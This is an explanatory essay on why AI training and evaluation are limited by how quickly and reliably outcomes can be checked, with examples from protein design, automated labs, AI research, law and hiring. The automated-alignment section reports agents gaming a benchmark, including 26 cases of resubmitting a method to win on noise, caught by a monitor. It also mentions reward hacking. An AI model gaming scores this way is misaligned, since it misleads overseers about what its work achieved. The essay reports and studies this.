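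In an experiment by Anthropic, nearly three-quarters of the protein designs that passed the first check, a computer screening, failed the second, a laboratory test. Claude ran specialist programs that design proteins and predict how they fit their targets, then chose the most promising designs. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 of them, and 354 (27%) bound to their targets, well above the 10–15% that Anthropic gives as typical.

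Success rates also varied widely by target, from 90% on some to zero on maltose-binding protein, where the laboratories confirmed none of the 90 designs. A model trained against the computed score would therefore get fairly good feedback on some targets and almost worthless feedback on others, with no sign of which was which.

One of the two Claude models designed several binders for TNFα, and the other designed none. Some of these binders also bound the monkey and mouse versions of TNFα. This matters for the animal tests because a protein that binds only human TNFα would fail in mice even if it worked in people.

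### How a good score can pick bad candidates

Suppose a developer scores a million designs. A hundred of them bind, and they score 9 out of 10. Another 20 don't bind but score 10 because they have a feature that the program scores incorrectly. The rest score lower. If the developer sends the top 20 to the laboratory, all of them fail.

If the developer had scored only 20,000 designs, they would probably have included about two real binders and none of the 20 misjudged designs. The larger search produces candidates that score higher but are worse. Reinforcement learning can add to this problem through reward hacking.

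The same thing can happen at the next check, the binding assay. A developer who selects for the tightest binding may end up with sticky proteins that would attach to many other things in the body. Anthropic had to leave out one target because it clumped and stuck non-specifically, which made the results impossible to interpret.

Testing a varied selection in the laboratory, instead of only the top scorers, gives some protection. So does testing often enough to correct the scoring program.

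### Stored and predicted results

One inexpensive way to check answers is to use experiments that other people have already done. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) does this for ether0, a 24-billion-parameter language model from the research organization FutureHouse. Its training alternated between reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and imitation of successful reasoning. The tasks included designing, completing and modifying molecules and working out how to make them.

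A program can check whether a proposed molecule has the required atoms and chemical groups, and it can compare a predicted reaction product with a stored result. Checking these answers is much like checking competition mathematics against an answer key. The ether0 paper reports that the model can answer questions that models without its kind of reasoning often can't.

The stored results also limit what the model can learn. According to the paper, ether0 probably won't do well on inorganic chemistry, such as generating crystal structures, because it trained mainly on organic molecules. Stored results don't cover molecules that nobody has made. And chemists publish far more reactions that worked than failed, so a model may get little practice at recognizing failures.

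A simulator can check a new molecule by calculating how it should behave. The result is only as reliable as the simulator's assumptions, and accurate simulations of large molecules can take a lot of computing.

Developers can also train a model to predict what an experiment would find. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results. The models picked the real abstract 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. Such predictions could help a laboratory decide which experiments to run first. As a training reward, they have the same weakness as the computed binding score, which also predicts an experiment's result.

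### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories lower the cost of experiments and return the measurements to an AI system, which plans the next round. In 2026, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried this on brewer's yeast with a laboratory robot called Eve. They had updated Eve with language models and automated reasoning, according to Wik (2026) in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*.

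The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* describes how researchers assembled about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and used a program to search them for logical rules. Combining the rules with measurements of the cells' chemistry gave 1,933 hypotheses about how 16 amino acids affect yeast under chemical stress. The team chose to test hypotheses about five of the amino acids.

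The language model GPT-4o planned the experiments. The robots grew each variant in ten separate cultures for about 20 hours, according to iXBT's *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026). Some predictions held up, such as that arginine would strengthen the effect of caffeine on growth. Others failed. For example, the system expected lysine to make yeast more sensitive to high sugar, but lysine protected the cells. In tests with formic acid, a control substance sometimes worked at least as well as the amino acid, so the researchers didn't count those results as confirmation. People still prepared the solutions, moved some plates between machines and reviewed the plans for safety.

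Google's prototype nearly accepted a false pass. ScienceNet.cn's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026) reports that the system designed molecules to recognize the muscle protein myoglobin and seemed to have found a better one, but added controls showed that the molecule didn't recognize the target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google also runs a cheaper check before the robot moves, using software to look for problems in the planned steps, such as a collision or an empty container.

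OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported the largest of these experiments, by number of tests, in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds. The cost of making the protein fell by about 40%. The experiment covered only one test protein, and the number of tests was less than 1% of the number of verdicts in DeepSeek's training run.

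AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, can operate more than 20 types of equipment from one typed request. Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that it ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster. If the weekly plate of 96 samples were also 3.2 times faster, the software test would still produce about 1,970 times as many results. Automation can remove waiting and manual work, but the yeast still needs 20 hours to grow.

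Lab automation also suits some experiments much better than others. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that robots are still far from handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

### The A-Lab dispute

A person or software has to interpret the data an instrument produces. If software does this, it becomes part of the check and can produce false passes of its own.

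The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic materials by mixing and heating powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. After robots heated a sample, an instrument recorded the pattern of X-rays it scattered, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target and estimated how much of the target the sample contained. If the amount was too low, the system tried another recipe.

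In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. They also objected that the predicted compounds gave every element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials two metals often share the same positions at random. Such disordered materials can have X-ray patterns very similar to those of the ordered versions. For about two-thirds of the claimed successes, they thought the sample was probably a known disordered material.

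The A-Lab's team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully. This is a fair defence of the robotics, since the laboratory did make and measure the samples, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty. If the software's results had been used as a training reward, they would have reinforced the same mistakes.

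Automated interpretation can work well when there is something to compare it with. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude raw files from a contract laboratory that had analysed a compound's structure and purity. Claude worked out the undocumented file format and confirmed its reading by reproducing the instrument's own totals for all 2,664 scans. Its purity figure was 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. On another measurement, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared, then checked again and found that only two had. But this was one routine sample, and the laboratory's result was available to check against. The A-Lab, by contrast, was trying to identify materials that nobody had measured before, if they were really new.

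### The enzyme claim

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a result from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed these down to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside one of the enzymes.

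The biology is partly confirmed. Anyone with the sequences can look for the repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that infected bacteria copy the repeats into separate pieces of RNA. Human scientists did all the experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", but the experiments so far haven't shown any gene editing.

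To check whether the finding was new, the agent searched the scientific literature for a description of the whole system. The enzyme itself was already known. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had identified the same sequences in 2022 and spent the following years studying them. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says the group called them "jumbotrons" and hadn't published the results, so a literature search could not have found them. He also disputes that the system resembles CRISPR.

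Mestre had used Claude extensively and shared drafts of his dissertation with it. He suggests that either his material somehow reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and directed the search more closely, than the word "autonomous" implies. In an email to CNN, quoted by Scripps News, he wrote that he finds the second explanation more plausible and that he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Two groups can find the same thing independently, and Amodei has said that a team at Stanford described a comparable but distinct system.

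More laboratory work can't settle who deserves credit, because an experiment that established exactly what the enzyme does would support Mestre's description and Anthropic's equally well. Settling it would take dated records from Copenhagen, the instructions and data that Anthropic gave the agents, and evidence of what was in the model's training data. Anthropic holds most of that evidence. A developer who wanted to reward a model for original discoveries would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a program can compare a result only with work it has access to.

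### Fields with and without a record of outcomes

Predictions of protein structure can be checked against many recorded experimental results. Scripps News attributes the strength of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts these structures, to a narrow, specialized set of data that scientists had collected over decades. Each structure had taken laboratory work to determine, but once it was recorded, a program could compare a prediction with it with almost no further effort. We can therefore infer little from AlphaFold's success about fields where nobody has yet done that work.

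Weather forecasting has an even better supply of results to check against, because thousands of stations measure the actual weather within days of each forecast, and the records go back decades. A developer can train a model on old forecasts without waiting for new measurements.

Finding out whether a drug lengthens human life would take decades, and even a mouse study takes two or three years. Researchers can measure chemical signs of ageing in the blood much sooner, but a drug could improve those signs without lengthening anyone's life. In ecology, a researcher studying the effect of a new predator on a lake can't see how the same lake would have changed without it, and no other lake is an exact copy.

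Nutrition has plenty of data, but much of it comes from large surveys of what people say they eat and which diseases they later get. People misremember their meals, and those who eat a lot of vegetables also tend to smoke less and exercise more. A model trained on these surveys could predict well who will fall ill and still be wrong about what would happen if somebody changed their diet, as in Wei's bison and broccoli example. A trial that assigned diets at random would measure the effect of diet better, but only if thousands of people kept to their assigned diets for years.

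## AI research: measurable experiments and unmeasured judgement

AI research employs few people, but automating it could speed up the automation of other work. If AI systems could improve AI with little human help, better models would arrive sooner, and they might be more capable at chemistry, law or further AI research. AI companies call this recursive self-improvement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

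Most AI experiments run entirely on computers, so they avoid the delays of growing yeast or testing a drug. Researchers can time rewritten training code, and they can test a new training method by comparing benchmark scores or the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts text. But no quick test shows whether a question was worth asking, what an unexpected result means, or whether an improvement in a small model will hold in a large one.

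### Which parts have a check

Epoch AI divides AI research and development into six phases, which OpenAI uses to classify the work its agents do. Hard-to-check work turns up in every phase:

| Phase | Quick to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Very little | Which question deserves the next month's computing power |
| Design | Whether a small trial lowers the loss | Whether the idea is new and worth a larger trial |
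| Build | Whether the code passes its tests, and how fast it runs | Whether a dataset teaches what its makers intended |
| Run | Whether the run has crashed | Whether an odd reading justifies stopping an expensive run |
| Analyse | Whether someone else gets the same numbers | What the numbers mean |
| Communicate | Whether a paper keeps to the page limit | Whether readers can tell what matters in it |

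How easily an idea can be tested also depends on the size of the experiment. An experiment on a small model might take one graphics processor half an hour, which allows 48 a day. A training run that occupies 10,000 processors for 30 days uses as much computing as 14.4 million of those experiments. Developers can't compare hundreds of ideas with runs that large, so they test ideas on small models and judge which ones will also work on large models.

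Suppose method A reaches a loss of 3.00 in a small run and method B reaches 3.10. Each tenfold increase in computing lowers A's loss by 5% and B's by 7%. A still leads with ten times the computing, by 2.85 to 2.88, but B leads with 100 times, by 2.68 to 2.71. A reward based on the small run would favour the wrong method for a large model, even though the measurement was accurate. Researchers can test several sizes and extend the trend, but they still have to judge whether it will continue.

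### Experiments with a fixed score

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

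Anthropic cautions that these numbers don't measure how much faster real training could become, because they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have presumably already removed the obvious inefficiencies from the code that trains Claude. Comparing models is more informative, since all the models had the same task.

Agents can also do well on less routine research problems, provided somebody supplies a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.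 However, Anthropic says the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied this approach to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agents never saw.

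On each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is the nth root of the product of n fractions. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. This avoids the weakness of the RL Feasibility Index, where a high score on one dimension can make up for a very low score on another. The program also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

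The score rose for all ten behaviours. For each one, the top method also beat the original model on another benchmark that wasn't used in the search. The gains mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. On sycophancy, for example, runs with the full set-up closed between 23% and 29% of the gap. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

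Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was.

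Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

Chen and colleagues point out that the agents can't work on failures that nobody has built a benchmark for. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works for days at a time, since each test would take much longer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, and that developers would then trust a model they shouldn't.

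### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

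The agents still often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The omitted tasks probably include many of the hardest to check, so the agents' record on research as a whole may be worse.

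High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. This is weak evidence on its own, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that implements it. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that came without a score. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One concerned the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus graphics processors for experiments. Researchers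 who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was how the agents decided what to try next. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on those ideas too quickly. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, several detectors failed, so the agent wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half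 of their budget for model use unspent.

An AI reviewer assessed the drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews might serve as a training reward if AI can recognize good research more reliably than it can produce it. Their experiment can't test this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To measure how often the reviewer wrongly rejects good papers, they would need to include some.

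Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems, so they weren't limited to one model. But developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers took an unproductive detour, and had models suggest a next step instead. A Claude judge, shown how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Nobody carried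 out the models' suggestions, so the judge had actual results only for the researcher's choices.

### What "leads 26%" means

Benchmarks mostly cover the parts of research that can be scored. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to forecast the automation of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking more than benchmarks, including how researchers spend their time.

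In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing its own index, which uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5, which would require AI to identify the problem as well as solve it.

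Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, which may leave out conversations where people decided what to do. Even if the index puts every task at the right level, it measures who did the work, so a task that Claude led from start to finish may still have been a poor use of time.

The index also doesn't show how much faster research has become. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled the pace.

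Staff may have overestimated the gain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, notes that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. A fourfold gain on some tasks is also compatible with a much smaller gain overall. Suppose coding and running experiments take up 60% of a project, and AI makes them four times as fast. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8x. If AI made them 52 times as fast, the speed-up would be 2.4x, and it could never exceed 2.5x unless the other 40% got faster too.

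### From checkable experiments to automated research

The best argument that checkable experiments will lead to automated research is that many cheap experiments can make up for poor judgement. A researcher who can test only one idea has to choose well, but a system that tests 150 needs only one to work. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental anyway, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In the alignment experiments, agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

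Judgement may also be trainable, because experiments eventually show which ideas worked. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether an untested method will succeed. A good predictor would let developers save expensive experiments for the most promising ideas.

Trying many ideas works only if the experiments are cheap and the score measures the right thing. In Anthropic's successful examples, people chose the problem and how to score it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what counted as good evidence, and did so badly. Large training runs are too expensive for trial and error on this scale, and OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. Faster experiments also produce more results for people to assess. Anthropic says that human code review is already a bottleneck and that its staff have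 far more ideas than they can pursue.

The evidence supports a substantial speed-up in the measurable parts of AI research, but not the conclusion that all AI research can be automated because its experiments can be checked. How much the remaining judgement matters depends largely on how often small experiments predict the results of large ones. The evidence on this is mixed so far. The alignment methods carried over to somewhat larger models, but the weak-to-strong result didn't carry over cleanly to production models.

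Developers could test a model's judgement directly by having it predict, from small runs, how a method will perform in a large one, and then comparing the prediction with the result. They already do large runs for other reasons, so the test would add little cost. But there would be few results, and they would cover only the methods someone had chosen to scale up.

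## Law, management and strategy: delayed, noisy and counterfactual outcomes

AI researchers usually learn within months whether a large training run worked. In law and management, the outcome of a decision can take years to appear. It may also depend largely on luck, or provide no evidence of how the alternatives would have turned out. These three problems are separate and have different remedies.

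Delay is the simplest of the three problems. Suppose a lawyer drafts a clause limiting what a software supplier must pay if its product fails. The product fails, the customer sues, and a court decides that the clause doesn't cover the loss. The lawyer gets clear feedback, but six years after drafting the clause. Many clauses are never tested in court because no dispute arises, and the absence of a dispute may reflect good drafting or just luck.

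Noise means that a good decision can have a bad result. Suppose a client can settle for $500,000 or go to trial, which costs $100,000 and offers a 70% chance of winning $1 million. The trial is worth $600,000 on average, so a client who can afford the risk should refuse the settlement. The client will still lose 30% of the time and end up $100,000 poorer. A training program that scored the advice by its result would penalize good advice in those cases.

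Some decisions can be judged only by comparison with a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under a different choice, which nobody can observe. If a board turns down a merger and profits then grow by 4% a year, the board was right only if profits would have grown more slowly after the merger. Waiting deals with delay, and averaging over more cases reduces noise, but neither reveals the counterfactual outcome. Researchers usually estimate one by comparing many similar cases in which people chose differently, which is hard here because no other company is identical to this one.

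### Many decisions, one outcome

A lawsuit might involve 40 decisions, such as which claims to bring and which experts to hire, and end in a single verdict. Working out how much each decision contributed to the verdict is called credit assignment. In the training procedure described earlier, every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so if a lawyer wins despite a bad cross-examination, training reinforces the cross-examination along with everything else.

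As with bad methods in mathematics, this partly corrects itself over many attempts. But the other 39 decisions, the facts and the judge also affect the verdict, which adds noise.

Forecasts made during a case can provide feedback before the verdict. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes a model that estimates the probability of each of three outcomes after every document in a case. If the client's estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% after a motion, a training program could credit the motion with those 10 points. The credit would be misleading if the forecast were inaccurate or had risen for another reason, such as a mistake by the other side.

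### How many cases a small improvement takes

Suppose a law firm tests a new way of preparing for trial that raises its win rate from 50% to 55%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and a test that would give a false alarm only 5% of the time if the method made no difference. The number of cases it needs in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% requirements. The 0.25 is the variance of a result equally likely to be a win or a loss, and the 0.05 is the difference in win rates. The firm therefore needs about 3,140 comparable cases in total, which would take more than 31 years at 100 cases a year.

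A verdict of this kind passes 55% of attempts with the better method and 50% with the worse one, so its margin as a check is only 0.05. A similar calculation for the earlier example of a check, which passes 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones, gives about four attempts per group.

Training doesn't require a significance test at every step, because the errors in many small, unreliable steps can average out. But averaging also uses up cases, and these 3,140 would be enough to answer only one question about how to prepare for trial.

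Now suppose each verdict takes two years. The delay doesn't increase the number of cases needed, and if they all ran at the same time, the firm would have its answer after two years. But as with slow laboratory experiments, the delay limits how often a model can build on what it has learned. Ten years would allow only five successive rounds of training.

Old cases also become less comparable with new ones. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) points out that judges, precedents and legislation change over time, and that differences between jurisdictions leave little data for each one.

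### What court records leave out

Developers can avoid the wait by using cases that courts have already decided. *JPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to predict Chinese criminal judgments. The model extracts the facts, identifies the relevant statutes, determines the charge and predicts the sentence. The reward depends on whether the reasoning is complete and consistent as well as legally correct. This teaches the model what courts tend to decide, but not what a lawyer could have done to change the decision.

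Some records also contain the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, of which only 12 did. Many of the others gave the model the text of the final judgment, which includes the verdict. According to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), researchers can rarely get the claim forms and case files that exist before a decision. A model may therefore rely on the judge's later description of the evidence, which a lawyer preparing for trial doesn't have.

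Complete files from every trial would still be misleading, because the disputes that go to trial aren't a random sample of all disputes. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, made this argument with a model in which both sides estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial only if

plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > extra cost of a trial ÷ damages.

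When the damages are $1 million and a trial costs the two sides $300,000 more than settling, they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, show why close cases are more likely to meet this condition. In a close case, the plaintiff might estimate the chance at 50% and the defendant at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff's case is very weak, the same disagreement about the facts might produce estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, so the two sides settle.

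Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this, but strong support for the more basic claim that tried cases differ systematically from settled ones. In the study they consider perhaps the best test, experts reviewed medical malpractice files from both settled and tried cases. Claims involving a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for other claims. At those rates, if half of all claims involved an error, only about 30% of tried claims would involve one. A model trained only on trials would underestimate how often patients have a good claim.

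The direction of the bias varies, so no standard correction will work. For a time in the thirteenth century, judges took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones, so the litigated cases were generally stronger. But a study of New York injury and other contingent-fee cases found little or no selection.

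### What hiring records leave out

An employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem*, which uses bail decisions as an example. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies judges who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. The records show whether released defendants committed crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decisions the system should improve.

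Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this because courts assign cases to judges almost at random. If a strict judge and a lenient judge receive similar defendants, researchers can use the outcomes of the extra people the lenient judge releases to estimate what would have happened if the strict judge had released them too. In a simulation, using the algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. But this method can't estimate outcomes for defendants whom every judge would jail.

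Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested two ways of choosing applicants for interviews at a Fortune 500 company. A conventional model selected the people it predicted the company was most likely to hire. An exploring model gave extra credit for uncertainty. If two applicants had the same predicted chance of being hired, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher, because interviewing that person would provide more new information.

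| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share eventually hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

Learning about applicants who were rare in the records lowered the exploring model's hiring success by about five points. The hiring rates are estimates, because Li and colleagues had to infer results for people the company never interviewed from the results of similar people it did interview. Being hired is also only a proxy for doing the job well, since it shows just that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small group of those hired. In that group, the models' scores tracked performance better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters.

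### Sorting legal work

Kapoor and colleagues sort legal tasks by whether they have a clear correct answer and whether all the relevant information is available. Information processing, such as categorizing requests for legal help, usually meets both criteria. Work that involves creativity, reasoning or judgement often has no clear answer. Predictions eventually have one, but much of the relevant information is missing when people make them. This sorting is still useful because it depends on the tasks, even though language models have improved greatly since 2024.

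Applied to five common legal tasks, it gives roughly this order:

| Task | Kind of work | What is quick to check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation checking | Information processing | Whether the case exists and contains the quotation | Whether it supports the argument |
| Document review | Information processing | Whether the choices match lawyers' labels | Borderline documents |
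| Drafting | Judgement | Missing sections and common errors | Whether the strategy is sound |
| Advice | Judgement and prediction | Whether the stated rule is current law | Whether the client would have done better otherwise |
| Negotiation | Judgement and prediction | The agreed price | What the other side would have accepted |

Citation errors reach the courts even though many are easy to catch. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about material that AI systems invented, and has built an automated reference checker from it. According to Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, the database distinguishes invented cases, false quotations, misrepresented cases and cases that a later court has overturned. Detecting invented cases and false quotations takes little more than a search. Misrepresentation is harder to detect because someone has to understand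 both the case and the argument that cites it.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number of such decisions at about 712 in December 2025. By 10 October 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, according to the legal technology site Vaquill (2026). The count also depends on how many lawyers use AI and how many errors courts notice, so it doesn't measure how often AI makes such errors. It does show that even an easy check doesn't prevent errors when nobody runs it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

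In document review, lawyers search large collections of files for those relevant to a lawsuit. Researchers have tested software for this in the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference, which *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Legal Data Mining* (2024) describes as a simulation of real legal scenarios. To estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, lawyers have to review a sample of those it rejected. If it rejects 990,000 documents and lawyers find five relevant ones in a random sample of 1,000, it has probably missed around 5,000. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as relevant. Kapoor and colleagues note that the side requesting documents generally wants more, while the side producing them wants to reveal less.

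Software can check drafts well for some specific mistakes. The US Social Security Administration uses software that flags a denial of benefits if the decision doesn't address one of the applicant's medical claims. It needs only the application and the decision. A model trained with this check as its reward would learn to mention every claim, but not to assess the claims fairly. A rubric could cover more of what makes a draft good.

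*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating law into formal code so that a verifier can supply the reward, with tests based on legal commentary and worked examples. This seems most promising for rules made up of dates, amounts and definite conditions, such as parts of tax law. A duty to act "reasonably" is much harder to translate. As with Lean, a verifier would accept answers that follow the code even if the code misstates the law.

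Advice and negotiation are the hardest of the five to check because someone else often has the missing information. A client who settles for $500,000 can't find out whether the other side would have paid $700,000, because the other side has good reason to keep its limit secret.

### Sorting management

Scheduling is among the easiest management tasks to check. A program can check almost instantly whether a rota covers every shift, gives workers enough rest and stays within budget, but it takes longer to find out whether the rota makes people quit.

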